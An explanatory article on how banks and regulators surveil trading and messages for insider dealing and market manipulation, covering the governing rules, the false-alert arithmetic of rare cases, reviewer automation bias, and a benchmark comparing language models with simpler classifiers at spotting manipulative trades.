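# Language models in financial market surveillance and insider-trading detection

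## How market surveillance works and where language models enter it

Market surveillance is the monitoring of orders, trades and communications for signs of insider trading or market manipulation. Banks and brokers monitor their staff and clients, exchanges monitor the trading they host, and regulators monitor whole markets. Surveillance long relied on numerical limits to flag trades, word lists to flag messages, and people to review what was flagged. Firms have since added language models, which are programs that are trained on large amounts of text and can classify, summarise and write it. A model may pick out suspicious chats, rank alerts from older systems, or draft the note explaining why an analyst closed a case.

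### Insider trading and market manipulation

In the United States, illegal insider trading generally means breaching a duty of trust by buying or selling a security on the basis of material non-public information (MNPI). This definition comes from *Insider Trading*, a page for investors by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator. It also covers passing on such information ("tipping") and trading on a tip. Information is material if it would matter to a reasonable investor or move the price.

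In an invented example, Maya works at a London bank that is advising on a takeover of Northmere, a food company whose shares trade at £4. The bid, due on Thursday, will be £5.50 a share. On Monday she tells her brother Tom, who buys 50,000 shares for £200,000. On Thursday the price jumps to £5.40, and Tom is £70,000 ahead. The planned bid is material non-public information (MNPI), so Maya breaks the law by tipping Tom, and Tom breaks it by trading. A fund manager who buys Northmere shares that Monday because the company's published accounts look good does nothing wrong, but the two purchases look alike in the trading records.

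European law calls insider trading "insider dealing". The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 596/2014* (2014), known as the Market Abuse Regulation, defines the offence as having inside information and using it to trade, and does not separately require a breach of duty.

Market manipulation is trading or spreading information to give a false picture of supply, demand or price. An annex to EU Regulation 2016/522 describes more than twenty forms of it (EUR-Lex, 2021). In spoofing, a trader places large orders on one side of the market, often away from the best price, to help execute a trade on the other side, and then cancels them. In a wash trade, the same person, or people acting together, are both buyer and seller, which creates the appearance of activity without transferring ownership or risk. In a pump-and-dump, a trader buys a share, drives up its price with further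 buying or misleading good news, and sells to the people who followed. Marking the close means trading when the exchange sets its closing price, in order to raise, lower or hold that price.

Most of these patterns also occur in legitimate trading. A pension fund may buy at the close because it has promised its clients the closing price, and traders cancel orders all day because prices move. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US derivatives regulator, defined spoofing as bidding or offering with the intent to cancel before execution. A legal commentary, *CFTC Provides Guidance on Disruptive Practices*, called that definition overbroad because traders probably cancel most bids and offers anyway. Manipulation differs from legitimate trading in intent, which order records rarely show directly but messages and calls sometimes do.

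### What firms monitor, and why they must

Firms monitor orders and trades (trade surveillance), as well as recorded phone calls and written messages such as emails and chats (communications surveillance).

In the EU, Article 16 of the 2014 Market Abuse Regulation requires companies that run trading venues to have systems to prevent and detect insider dealing and manipulation. Anyone who arranges or executes trades professionally must have systems to detect suspicious orders and trades, and must notify the regulator without delay once they have a reasonable suspicion. The United Kingdom kept the article after leaving the EU, and notifications there go to the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA).

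The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2016/957* (2016) requires firms to be able to analyse every transaction and order, including quotes, changes and cancellations. Their systems must produce alerts for review, and trained staff must carry out "an appropriate level of human analysis". Firms must audit these arrangements at least once a year. A firm may use an outside provider to analyse the data and generate the alerts, but it remains fully responsible, must keep enough expertise to judge the provider's work, and must have direct access to the relevant information about how the alerts are generated. These outsourcing rules would apply to a bank that uses a vendor's hosted model to generate its market-abuse alerts.

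Article 16 covers orders and transactions but does not mention messages. Messages become part of surveillance partly because the Delegated Regulation requires a firm reporting a suspicion to take account of all the information available to it, and partly because of separate record-keeping rules.

US rules address messages more directly. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry body that oversees US brokers, requires in *3110. Supervision* that a registered principal, a licensed supervisor, review internal communications and correspondence with outsiders. Firms can decide what to review based on risk, so nobody has to read every message. But the firm must record who reviewed which message, when, and what it did about any significant problem, and "merely opening a communication is not sufficient review". A supervisor may delegate some of the work to unregistered staff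 but remains responsible for it. A separate paragraph of the rule requires firms to look for trades that may involve insider trading or manipulation and to investigate them promptly. In July 2026, FINRA proposed relaxing its rules on communications with the public but left correspondence under the existing risk-based standards, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026).

FINRA has a narrower rule for telephone calls. An SEC notice on the rulebook lists Rule 3170, which covers the tape recording of registered persons, as applying only to "certain firms."

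### One alert from start to finish

Tom's broker records his order on Monday and the price jump on Thursday. That night, the broker's system checks which clients bought Northmere shortly before the news, and Tom's purchase raises an alert.

An analyst then does the first-level review and either closes the alert or passes it to an investigator. Analysts close most alerts at this stage, because true cases are rare among the millions of items that firms monitor. The analyst looks at Tom's account history and checks whether any public news or research would explain the purchase. If he bought on this scale every week, she would probably close the alert, but he has never held more than £10,000 in one company, and he paid the money in on Monday morning.

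The investigator who takes over looks for a link between Tom and the deal. She can find out where he works and whether he has other accounts. She cannot read Maya's messages, which are on another firm's systems, and Maya's bank cannot see Tom's account. The American rule would not close that gap. A FINRA member's trade review covers its employees' accounts, as well as accounts at the firm that employees control or that belong to their spouses or dependent children. It does not cover an independent brother's account at another broker. Each firm may hold half of the evidence, and often only the regulator can combine it.

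Once the suspicion is reasonable, the broker must send the FCA a suspicious transaction and order report (STOR). The procedure comes from European Commission rules that the UK has largely kept. The suspicion must rest on facts, and the firm may not delay the report to add later trades. Nobody may tell Tom about the report or ask him questions that would reveal it. Firms have to judge each case individually, so they should not forward every alert. They must keep their analysis and their reasons for reporting or not reporting for five years, and give them to the regulator on request. When a language model drafts the note that closes an examined alert, its text can therefore become part of a legal record.

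In the United States, a firm with investment banking business reports its internal investigations to FINRA every quarter. If the firm concludes that someone broke the rules on insider trading or manipulation, it has five business days to file a report.

The FCA received 3,806 STORs in 2025, of which 3,124 concerned insider dealing and 679 market manipulation. *Tom Bushnell helps explain 21% drop in insider dealing STORs* (2026), a note from the law firm Hickman & Rose, describes the reports as one of the main triggers of FCA insider dealing investigations. The 21% drop could mean less abuse, better filtering by firms, or more missed cases.

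### How lexicons and threshold rules work, and why they fail

A lexicon is a list of words and phrase rules that raises an alert when a message matches it. In a letter to the CFTC, the surveillance software vendor Behavox (2024) gave a sample rule that raises an alert when one of several spellings of "spoof" or "layer" appears within two words of a term such as "algo", "market" or "bids". The rule catches "Those are spoof bids" but misses "Those are fake bids", because "fake" is not on the list. It also misses "Those bids are just to spoof", because three words separate "bids" and "spoof". Typos such as "spooff" also prevent a match, as does filler such as "uhhh, yeah" in a telephone transcript when it pushes the two terms too far apart.

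A vendor with a rival product picked those examples, and a compliance team could add "fake" to the list tomorrow. But every addition also catches more innocent messages. A lexicon that includes "between us" would flag a colleague who writes, "Keep this between us until Friday, we're throwing Dana a surprise party." It would miss Maya's message to Tom, "If I were you I'd sort out that Northmere thing before Thursday," because nothing in it is on the list. Her message is incriminating only to someone who knows that she is working on the bid and that the bid is due on Thursday. A firm could list the name of every company on which it is advising, but the lexicon would then flag every legitimate message in which the deal team names one of them.

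Trade surveillance uses threshold rules, which raise an alert when a number passes a preset limit. According to Deloitte's *Augmenting trade surveillance programs with artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2024), their appeal is that they are simple to understand and build on. For example, a rule might flag any client who buys within five days before a price jump of at least 20% and gains more than £50,000. Tom, an insider trader who gained £70,000 on Northmere shares, would trigger it. So would an index fund that had to buy Northmere that week because the index changed its membership. If Tom had split the purchase with a friend, each would have gained £35,000 and neither would have been flagged. The firm can lower the limit and get more alerts on innocent clients, or raise it and miss more insider trading.

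One partial remedy is to compare each client's trades with that client's usual trading. If Tom's purchases average £5,000 with a standard deviation of £2,000, then £200,000 is 97.5 standard deviations above his average, and almost any limit would catch it. A hedge fund that trades millions every day could make the same purchase on the same tip and stay well within its normal range. Deloitte also notes that a large firm ends up with separate models for different products and markets and even more limits to maintain, which makes mistakes more likely.

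The choice of time window causes similar problems. A rule that adds up each day's orders will miss a scheme spread thinly over two weeks, and it can miss one that lasts a few seconds on a busy day. In April 2026 the European Commission sent the Council of the EU amendments, set out in *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2026), under which firms and regulators may assess signs of manipulation over periods longer or shorter than a day. The text identifies thinly traded instruments and algorithmic trading as the cases where this matters most.

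### A language-model pipeline, step by step

Language models enter at two points. A firm can run one directly on its communications, in place of the lexicon or beside it, so that the model's output determines which messages become alerts. Or the firm can keep its old rules and use a model to sort the alerts they produce. Deloitte describes this second layer for trade surveillance, where a machine-learning model scores each alert partly by how the compliance department classified similar alerts in the past. A second layer can save reviewers' time, but it cannot recover anything the original rules missed, such as Maya's message.

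Order and trade records are mostly numbers, and Deloitte lists models of time series, trader networks and unusual behaviour for analysing them. Language models are more relevant to the messages, calls and paperwork around an alert. Deloitte advises against machine learning where it would add little, such as in a simple check for wash trades or at a small firm with a manageable volume of trading.

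The following sequence draws on documents from companies that sell these systems, which are useful for understanding how the products are built but are not evidence of how well they work.

In the first step, capture, the system collects messages from each channel that the firm records and puts them into one format. It then threads them, joining replies into conversations with the participants and times attached. A conversation on a private phone that the firm does not record never enters the pipeline, so no model can analyze it. Most products also remove spam, newsletters and legal disclaimers at this stage. Behavox uses simpler and more transparent models for this filter and accepts slightly weaker performance, reasoning that missed spam causes at most a false alert. But the filter can also mistake a real message for a newsletter and remove it before any risk model processes it.

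Next, speech recognition software transcribes calls, and a translation engine may translate other languages into the one the model handles best. Mistakes at this stage carry through to every later step. If the software writes "north mere" or "no more" for "Northmere", the transcript no longer contains the one word that ties the call to a deal.

The model also needs a definition of what to look for. A trained classifier learns this from examples. Behavox takes a model pre-trained on general text and trains it further on thousands of sample sentences for each type of risk. The resulting model compares each new sentence with the patterns in those samples. A generative model can instead use a definition written in plain language in a prompt. For example, a firm might instruct it to raise an alert when someone shares or hints at unpublished information about a deal, but to exclude published research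 and talk within the approved deal team. The firm can then change the policy by rewriting the prompt, whereas a classifier would need new examples and further training.

Products also differ in how much text they assess at once. Behavox's models work sentence by sentence, while *AI in Surveillance*, a guide from the vendor Global Relay, describes a model that processes whole conversations. The difference matters for veiled remarks. "Did you get it done?" followed by "yes, all in before the bell" might be suspicious only when read after twenty earlier messages about Northmere. Even a whole conversation may not be enough if the decisive fact, that Maya was on the deal team, is recorded in another database.

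A classifier outputs a label, such as "possible insider trading", usually with a score. The score gives a degree of confidence, whereas a lexicon either matches or does not, and the firm chooses the score above which a message becomes an alert. A classifier can also take word order into account. Behavox contrasts "Fill me before the client", in which a trader puts his own order ahead of a customer's, with the harmless "Fill the client before me". The company distrusts explanations that highlight the important words, because "fill", "before" and "client" would be highlighted in both messages. Generative models can add a rationale, which is a written reason for the alert. Global Relay describes a model that works through the conversation first and writes its rationale after it has found a message suspicious. A rationale is easier for a reviewer to use than a score alone, but it may not give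 the real reason for the label, and supervisors care whether it does.

The firm then routes items by score. It might send those with high scores straight to an investigator and middling ones to first-level review, and drop the rest. Deloitte recommends controls "below the line", which in practice means that people regularly check items that scored too low to become alerts. Without these checks, a firm has little way to learn what its model misses.

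A person then decides whether to close the alert or take it further, as the European and American rules expect. The firm uses these decisions to train the model, adjust a score limit or reword a prompt. Because analysts review only the alerts that reach them, their decisions provide plenty of correction for false alarms but almost none for missed cases. If analysts have been closing a certain type of alert too quickly for years, a model trained on their decisions will learn to do the same.

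### Classifiers, generative models and agents

Vendors call all of these systems AI, but the differences between them affect what a firm can test. A small classifier trained for one task takes in text and returns a label and a score. It needs little enough computing power to run on every message. The same version gives the same answer to the same sentence, so a firm can test it on a fixed set of examples. It does not explain its labels, and it may perform poorly on behaviour that was rare or absent in its training data.

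A general generative model, like those behind public chatbots, has not been trained specifically for this task and works from instructions. It can assess a long exchange, follow slang or a change of language, and explain its answer in sentences. However, small changes in the prompt can change its answers, and it may give different answers to the same input on different runs. A provider can also replace the model with a new version, and test results from the old version may not hold for the new one. Many systems combine the two types, using a classifier that needs little computing power to screen the whole stream and a larger model to review the small part it flags.

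An AI agent is a language model that takes several steps and uses tools. Given the alert on Tom, an agent could fetch his trading history, search the news for Northmere, look up his employer, compare the purchase with his earlier ones and draft a case file. Vendors use the term more loosely. Global Relay calls models "agentic" if they reason through a problem in steps instead of classifying it in one pass, whether or not they use outside tools. FINRA first addressed the risks of agents in its December 2025 oversight report, according to *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), a client note by the law firm Debevoise. Dewan's *FINRA Annual Regulatory Oversight Report Highlights GenAI and Cyber Threats* mentions hallucination, the confident production of false statements, as one of these risks.

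An agent also changes what the reviewer sees. An analyst who gets a score and a message still has to look up the rest of the case herself, whereas a finished file shows her the records the agent selected. If the agent searched for Tom's employer but not his relatives, the file will omit Maya even though it looks complete.

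## The arithmetic of false alarms and missed cases

True cases are so rare among the messages and trades a firm monitors that even a very accurate model raises mostly false alerts. The number of false alerts and missed cases depends on three rates. The base rate (b) is the share of monitored items that are true cases. Recall (r) is the share of true cases the model flags, and the false-positive rate (f) is the share of innocent items it flags.

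### From the base rate to the alert queue

Suppose a firm monitors N messages. Nb of them are true cases, and the system flags Nbr of these. The other N(1 − b) messages are innocent, and the system flags N(1 − b)f of them. Precision, the share of alerts that are correct, is the number of true alerts divided by the number of all alerts. N cancels out, which leaves:

precision = br / (br + (1 − b)f)

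Suppose a bank's staff send 1,000,000 messages a day, 20 of which are true cases. A model with 90% recall flags 18 of the 20. If it also flags 1% of innocent messages, it raises about 10,000 false alerts, and its precision is 18 out of 10,018, or 0.18%. A better model with the same recall flags only 0.01% of innocent messages, so it raises about 100 false alerts and its precision is about 15%. The two models have almost the same overall accuracy, at about 99% and 99.99%.

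The two models need very different numbers of staff. If an analyst spends three minutes on each alert and reviews for seven hours a day, the first model creates about 500 hours of work a day, enough for 72 analysts, and the second creates six hours, enough for one. *The 2026 Surveillance Benchmarking Survey & Report* (2026) by 1LoD, which runs a network of surveillance managers, found that 80% of firms had 20 or fewer full-time staff reviewing alerts on electronic messages. One global bank told 1LoD that an institution like itself might get 650,000 such alerts a year. That is about 2,600 per working day, or work for 19 analysts at the same pace.

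*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) is the classic statement of the problem in computer security. It describes a small computer installation that logs 1,000,000 records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records, which is the same base rate as at the invented bank. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be true. At that rate, 58% of alarms would still be true if recall fell to 70%, so the false-positive rate matters far more than recall. At the bank, raising the first model's recall from 90% to 100% would lift precision from 0.18% to 0.20%. The base-rate fallacy is to ignore b and assume that an alarm from a 99% accurate detector is 99% likely to be true.

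Axelsson had to assume the base rate, but later figures from working systems look similar. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of research, cites one large security operation where about 0.01% of daily alerts were related to real attacks. The rate was similar at banks in 2019, when the accounting firm PwC surveyed 21 of them. According to PwC's article *Market abuse and surveillance* (2019), on Informa Connect, surveillance systems at 17 of these banks raised 11 million alerts a year in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, and one alert in 12,000 ended in a STOR. That ratio only approximates precision, since a STOR requires only a reasonable suspicion and analysts may have closed some true cases.

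Precision measured in a test does not carry over to live use, because test sets usually contain a much higher share of true cases. On 1,000 messages, half of them suspicious, the bank's first model would raise 450 true alerts and five false ones, for a precision of 99%. Developers often summarise a model with an ROC curve, which plots recall against the false-positive rate at each score limit. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) points out that precision depends on the base rate, while ROC summaries do not. A buyer who sees only the curve has to calculate live precision from the formula, using an estimate of the firm's base rate.

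The same relation is easier to use in odds form, as in *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025). The odds that a flagged message is a true case equal r/f multiplied by the odds before the model ran. For the first model r/f is 90, but the odds start at 1 to 49,999, so they end at about 1 to 556. For an alert to be more likely true than false, the model would have to flag fewer than 18 of every million innocent messages.

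A firm can also raise the base rate by monitoring only higher-risk messages. Suppose deal teams send 10,000 of the bank's messages to outside addresses, and these include five of the 20 true cases. If the bank monitored only those messages, the first model's precision would be about 4%, roughly 24 times its precision on the whole stream, but the other 15 cases would go unmonitored.

### Two filters in a row

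Suppose the bank adds a second model to check the messages the first one flags. The first model, with 95% recall and a 2% false-positive rate, flags 19 of the 20 true cases and about 20,000 innocent messages. The second model flags 90% of those true cases and 1% of those innocent messages, which leaves about 200 false alerts. The combined recall is 90% of 95%, or 85.5%.

The 1% figure assumes that the second model can correctly judge most of the messages that the first got wrong. But the 20,000 messages it receives are the innocent ones that look most like misconduct. A model that reacts to secretive phrasing will flag "Keep this between us until Friday", and a second model trained on similar examples may flag it again. If the second model wrongly flags 10% of the messages it receives, about 2,000 false alerts remain. At three minutes an alert, the set-ups compare as follows.

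| Set-up | True cases flagged, of 20 | False alerts a day | Precision | Review hours a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model, f = 1% | 18 | 10,000 | 0.18% | 501 |
| One model, f = 0.01% | 18 | 100 | 15% | 6 |
| Two stages, second passes 1% | 17.1 | 200 | 7.9% | 11 |
| Two stages, second passes 10% | 17.1 | 2,000 | 0.85% | 101 |

A second model may also repeat the first one's mistakes because it receives the first one's verdict along with the message. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) tests for this in software security, where a language model audits code that a scanning program has already checked. One remedy it tests is making the model commit to an answer before it gets the scanner's result. A bank could test for the same problem by giving its second model the same messages with and without the first model's score.

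A firm that reports a large fall in alerts has described only the false-alert column of this table unless it also reports recall.

### When an alert is worth reviewing

A simple rule is to review an item when the probability of misconduct, multiplied by the loss from missing it, exceeds the cost of the review. If an analyst costs £40 an hour, a three-minute review costs £2. An alert from the bank's first model has a 0.18% chance of being true, so reviewing it is worthwhile if a missed case costs more than about £1,100. A regulator's fine could easily exceed that, so the bank should apparently review all 10,000 alerts.

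The rule applies to each additional alert, though, because the average can look acceptable even when the extra alerts aren't worth their cost. Suppose the bank lowers the score limit on a single model, raising recall from 80% to 90% and the false-positive rate from 0.01% to 1%. Each day it catches two more true cases and gets about 9,900 more false alerts, so each extra case costs about £9,900 in analysts' time. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the same dilemma for computer networks, where acting on every signal is expensive and ignoring signals makes the detector useless.

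The rule's weakness is that nobody knows the loss or the true probability. A missed case may never be discovered and cost the firm nothing, or it may lead to a heavy fine. The firm's accounts also omit the losses of investors who traded against the insider and the harm to an innocent employee whose messages an investigator reads.

A model's score is a poor substitute for the probability that a message is suspicious. If a developer trained the model on equal numbers of suspicious and innocent messages, a score of 0.9 means at best that nine in ten messages with that score were suspicious in that mixture. At the bank's base rate, the same evidence gives a probability of about 0.018%. The firm can correct for this only if it knows its base rate, which requires knowing how many cases it misses.

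### Why recall is hard to measure

Precision is fairly easy to estimate, because somebody looks at every alert. Nobody normally looks at the about 990,000 messages that the bank's first model dismisses each day, two of which are true cases. If the bank calculated recall from only the cases it knows about, it would get 18 out of 18 instead of 18 out of 20.

A firm can miss suspicious trading for years without noticing. *Market Watch 79* (2024), an FCA newsletter on market conduct, describes a firm whose insider-dealing model needed both a large price move and a news story to raise an alert. Nobody had switched on the news feed, so the model raised no alerts for over three years. The firm found out only when the FCA asked about suspicious trading that the firm had not reported.

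The second firm's model for corporate bonds had a coding mistake that let it raise an alert only if the firm traded the bond on the day its price moved, so it could miss insider dealing in rarely traded bonds entirely. This firm had less reason to worry than the first, because its model raised a reasonable number of good alerts, some of which led to STORs, and the firm took this good precision as a sign that recall was good too. The compliance team discovered the mistake after front-office staff raised a concern and the team found no matching alert. In 1LoD's survey, 93% of banks were confident or very confident that their surveillance could detect future market abuse, but such confidence is hard to justify without an estimate of what the surveillance misses.

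The direct remedy is to check a random sample of dismissed items (below-the-line checking), but the sample has to be very large. If a share p of the dismissed items are true cases, the chance of finding none in n random draws is (1 − p) to the power n. Setting that chance to 5% gives a p of roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule, in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, to surgeons who might conclude that a complication never happens because they had not yet seen it.

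Suppose the bank's analysts read 3,000 dismissed messages, which takes 150 hours, and find nothing. The rate of missed cases could still be as high as 0.1%, or about 1,000 in a million messages. With 1,000 misses and 18 cases caught, recall would be below 2%. The analysts therefore can't tell from this sample whether the model catches most cases or almost none. The sample had about a 0.6% chance of including either of the two cases that the model actually missed.

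An upper limit also gives only the highest plausible rate, not the likely one. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that it can mislead when people use it in later decisions, and recommends starting from what is already known about the rate. Few compliance officers would believe that one message in a thousand is an insider's tip. But what they know about the rate comes largely from cases that surveillance caught. Because this leaves out missed cases, their estimate may be too low, just as the recall figure is too high.

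Sampling works better where misconduct is more likely. If the bank draws its 3,000 messages from the roughly 10,000 that deal teams send to outsiders and finds no misconduct, it can estimate that the group contains no more than about ten missed cases, but it learns nothing about everyone else's messages.

Another method is to plant invented cases and count how many the system flags. If it flags 90 out of 100, its recall for messages of that kind is probably between about 82% and 95%. But compliance staff wrote the messages, and a real insider may write differently.

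### What people do with a queue of false alerts

These calculations all assume that an analyst recognises every true case in the queue. Most experiments on whether people miss rare targets use images. In the first such study, Wolfe and colleagues found that people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

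In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) pooled 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. When targets became rare, people demanded more evidence before reporting one. The shift was large, at 1.8 standard deviations, although smaller studies reported bigger shifts, which may be a sign of publication bias. People did not clearly become worse at telling targets from other items.

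Analysts who review alerts may or may not behave in the same way. The shift was larger when the frequency of targets fell further, and targets were far rarer in the bank's first queue (0.18%) than in most of the pooled experiments (2% to 5%). But the shift was also larger when people learned after every answer whether they had been right, and analysts seldom find that out. Caruso and colleagues also describe classification tasks in which people without feedback did the reverse and began to count borderline items as targets. Judging an ambiguous chat is arguably closer to classification than to spotting a knife in an X-ray image, so some analysts might escalate too much.

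Alert fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from handling too many alerts, most of them false. Axelsson found no experiments on it in computer security but drew on research in power stations, paper mills and ships. He concluded that most operators would lose faith in a device by the time half its alarms were false. A bank may not notice alert fatigue, because an alert closed carelessly can look the same in the records as one closed carefully. The FCA has found weak or missing quality checks on the first sorting of alerts, according to PwC's summary, *FCA highlights shortcomings in market abuse surveillance*.

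If analysts overlook true cases among the alerts, a bank can find fewer cases with the system that flags more of them. The first model flags 90% of true cases in a queue of 10,018 alerts. If analysts overlooked 30% of those cases, the bank would find 63% of all cases. The better two-stage filter flags 85.5% of true cases, but it leaves only about 217 alerts, and nearly 8% of them are true. If analysts overlooked 15% of the cases in that shorter queue, the bank would find 73%. Both miss rates are guesses, but a firm could measure its own by planting known cases in each queue.

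### When the machine recommends an answer

Reviewers often see a score or a draft decision before they make up their minds. Automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on such advice, can lead them to follow a wrong recommendation or overlook something because the machine did not flag it.

Wrong AI advice can mislead even experts. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), 27 radiologists rated mammograms with AI advice that was deliberately made wrong in 12 of 40 cases. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of cases correctly when the advice was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Among very experienced readers, the rate fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

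*The message matters* (Patterson and Kunar, 2024) looked at how the software presents its advice. In four experiments, 152 non-experts each searched 300 mammograms, 30 of which contained a cancer. The software flagged 20 of the 30 and wrongly flagged 90 healthy images. Overall, participants missed more of the cancers that it had not flagged, although one of the four experiments found the opposite. The effect was stronger when the software labelled every image, including those it judged clear, than when it marked only suspicious ones. By analogy, a surveillance model that writes "no concern" on low-scoring alerts might do more harm than one that leaves them unlabelled.

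In the experiment closest to compliance work, *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked greenhouse-gas emissions figures that an AI system had supposedly extracted from tables in company reports. Participants who had to enter the right figure whenever they rejected one rejected fewer figures, both wrong and correct, so their overall accuracy did not suffer. Participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits but only 31% of those that required them to apply the reporting rules. People who were sceptical of AI were more accurate, while a bonus for the best performers made no difference. The lower rejection rate and the missed rule-based errors are both a concern when a model recommends closing an alert, because escalating an alert usually takes more work than closing it and many alerts depend on rules.

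*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four used experts doing tasks from their own field, while many of the others used online workers with little at stake. A trained analyst who answers for her decisions may well do better than an online worker, although Dratsch's radiologists showed the bias despite their expertise. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise concludes that the size of the bias seems to depend on the task, the interface and accountability.

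Some remedies have experimental support. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, found that people missed fewer cancers, with no increase in false alarms, when they searched an image before seeing the software's marks. In *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, people who were told about the software's failings depended on it less but still benefited from it. Written explanations are less certain to help. Research reviewed in *Trusting the Tool* found that they can increase over-reliance, but that they reduce it when checking the machine's answer is easier than doing the task alone. A rationale that quotes the suspicious messages and links to them would be easier to check than one that only summarises them.

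Planted cases can keep reviewers alert as well as measure what they miss. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had 102 students look for a letter T among Ls when only one display in ten contained it. The students found more of the real targets when the researchers mixed in 50 extra displays with a T and pointed it out after each answer. Further experiments suggested that the benefit extends only to targets that closely resemble the planted ones, so planting only blunt tips might do little to help a bank's analysts spot veiled ones. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, planted cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image. Having a second person read every alert would add 11 hours of work a day at the invented bank with the better two-stage filter, and 500 with its first model.

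## Controlled tests on order and trade records

In a controlled test, researchers know in advance which records are manipulative, so they can measure recall as well as precision. A bank can seldom do this with live alerts. But researchers have to invent the manipulation or take it from a regulator's case, and these examples may not resemble the abuse that a bank is missing.

*ReguSim* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test, run in late September 2026 on four language models: Anthropic's Claude Fable, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The researchers built two environments. In ReguSim, a language model trades in a simulated market while a program checks every order against the rules. In ReguBench, a language model monitors invented trading records for manipulation. The researchers reached all four models through a third-party service, so they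 could not confirm which model answered each request.

### What the monitor had to do

ReguBench's main panel has 900 marked records from 225 synthetic scenarios. Each scenario is a sequence of 60, 200 or 500 records in which a program mixes one type of manipulation with innocent noise. The five types are wash trading, spoofing, pump-and-dump, marking the close and churning, which here means repeated buying and selling that barely changes an account's holdings. Each scenario has four marked records, two from the manipulation and two from the noise, so half of the 900 are manipulative.

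For each marked record, the prompt includes up to four records before it and four after it. Each line gives the time, account, side (buy or sell), quantity, price and, where available, the order's status. The prompt describes each type of manipulation in a sentence but contains no solved examples. Neutral identifiers replace the account names, so the prompt shows which orders came from the same account but not who owns it.

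In one of the easier cases, an account cancels seven large orders within nine records, while its two filled orders are for only 49 and 52 shares. The marked record is one of the cancelled orders, and all four models correctly flagged it as spoofing. In a harder case, account A repeatedly buys and sells 300 shares, but the marked record is a purchase of 29 shares by account B, which then sells 39. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable correctly did not flag the purchase. Kimi and DeepSeek called it wash trading, possibly because of A's trades around it. Luo and colleagues found that older models had made several errors of this kind, treating suspicious trades nearby as evidence against the marked one. In a real investigation, such an error could put an innocent client under suspicion for someone else's trading.

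### How the models scored

The main measure is F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is high only when both are high:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Luo and colleagues calculated an F1 score for each of 45 combinations of manipulation type, difficulty and market regime, then averaged the scores. The overall F1 therefore differs slightly from one calculated directly from overall precision and recall.

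Two simpler programs also received the same few records as the language models. One applies fixed rules, such as flagging a large cancelled order. The other uses logistic regression, a standard statistical method that multiplies each measurement by a weight and converts the total into a probability. Its 17 measurements, all taken from those records, include the size of the marked order and the share of cancelled orders.

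| Score (%) | Claude Fable | Kimi K3 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | GPT-6 Astra | Fixed rules | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1, wash trading | 73.4 | 69.6 | 69.0 | 66.7 | 76.4 | 81.3 |
| F1, spoofing | 83.5 | 74.9 | 75.9 | 80.6 | 83.4 | 100.0 |
| F1, pump-and-dump | 45.5 | 71.4 | 43.5 | 36.6 | 51.8 | 76.8 |
| F1, churning | 80.0 | 68.0 | 65.2 | 66.4 | 85.3 | 88.0 |
| F1, marking the close | 67.7 | 70.5 | 58.5 | 52.5 | 53.1 | 100.0 |
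| Overall F1 | 70.0 | 70.9 | 62.4 | 60.6 | 70.0 | 89.2 |
| Precision | 75.1 | 59.5 | 61.6 | 62.6 | 79.7 | 90.4 |
| Recall | 75.3 | 91.7 | 76.7 | 70.9 | 72.2 | 90.4 |

These F1 scores are less impressive than they look, because half the records in the panel are manipulative and a monitor that flagged every record would score 66.7% (100% recall and 50% precision). GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek scored below that, and Kimi scored only about four points above it.

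Kimi found 91.7% of the manipulative records, but it flagged about 77% of the panel, with a precision of 59.5%. Its scores on the five types were all between 68% and 75%, close to what indiscriminate flagging would achieve, even on the two types where it beat the other language models. Claude Fable had almost the same overall F1 but was far more selective, with 75.3% recall and 75.1% precision. Comparing the two on F1 alone would hide the fact that Kimi flagged about two and a half times as many innocent records.

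All four models did best on spoofing, where the records show which orders the account cancelled. Every model except Kimi did worst on pump-and-dump, perhaps partly because of how the test labels records. The generating program labels a record as part of a pump-and-dump if the designated account made it in the middle fifth of the scenario, and as marking the close if it is among the last three in an invented trading period. The monitor sees at most nine records, with no indication of where they fall in the scenario, so it sometimes has to guess.

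### Why logistic regression won

Logistic regression beat every language model by 18 to 29 points on the same visible evidence. But Luo and colleagues had trained it on 900 labelled records from other scenarios, while the language models were given no examples. The same program generated the training and test scenarios, so the classifier could also learn patterns in the program's output that have little to do with manipulation.

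Order size is probably one of these habits. The program gives every manipulative trade in the marking-the-close scenarios a size of 800 shares, and uses 300 for churning and mostly 500 for wash trading. A classifier with access to order size could learn these numbers from the training set, but the language models had no way to learn them. This would help explain how logistic regression scored 100% on marking the close even though its input did not show where the trading period ended. Real manipulators' order sizes vary more, so the classifier's lead would probably shrink on real data.

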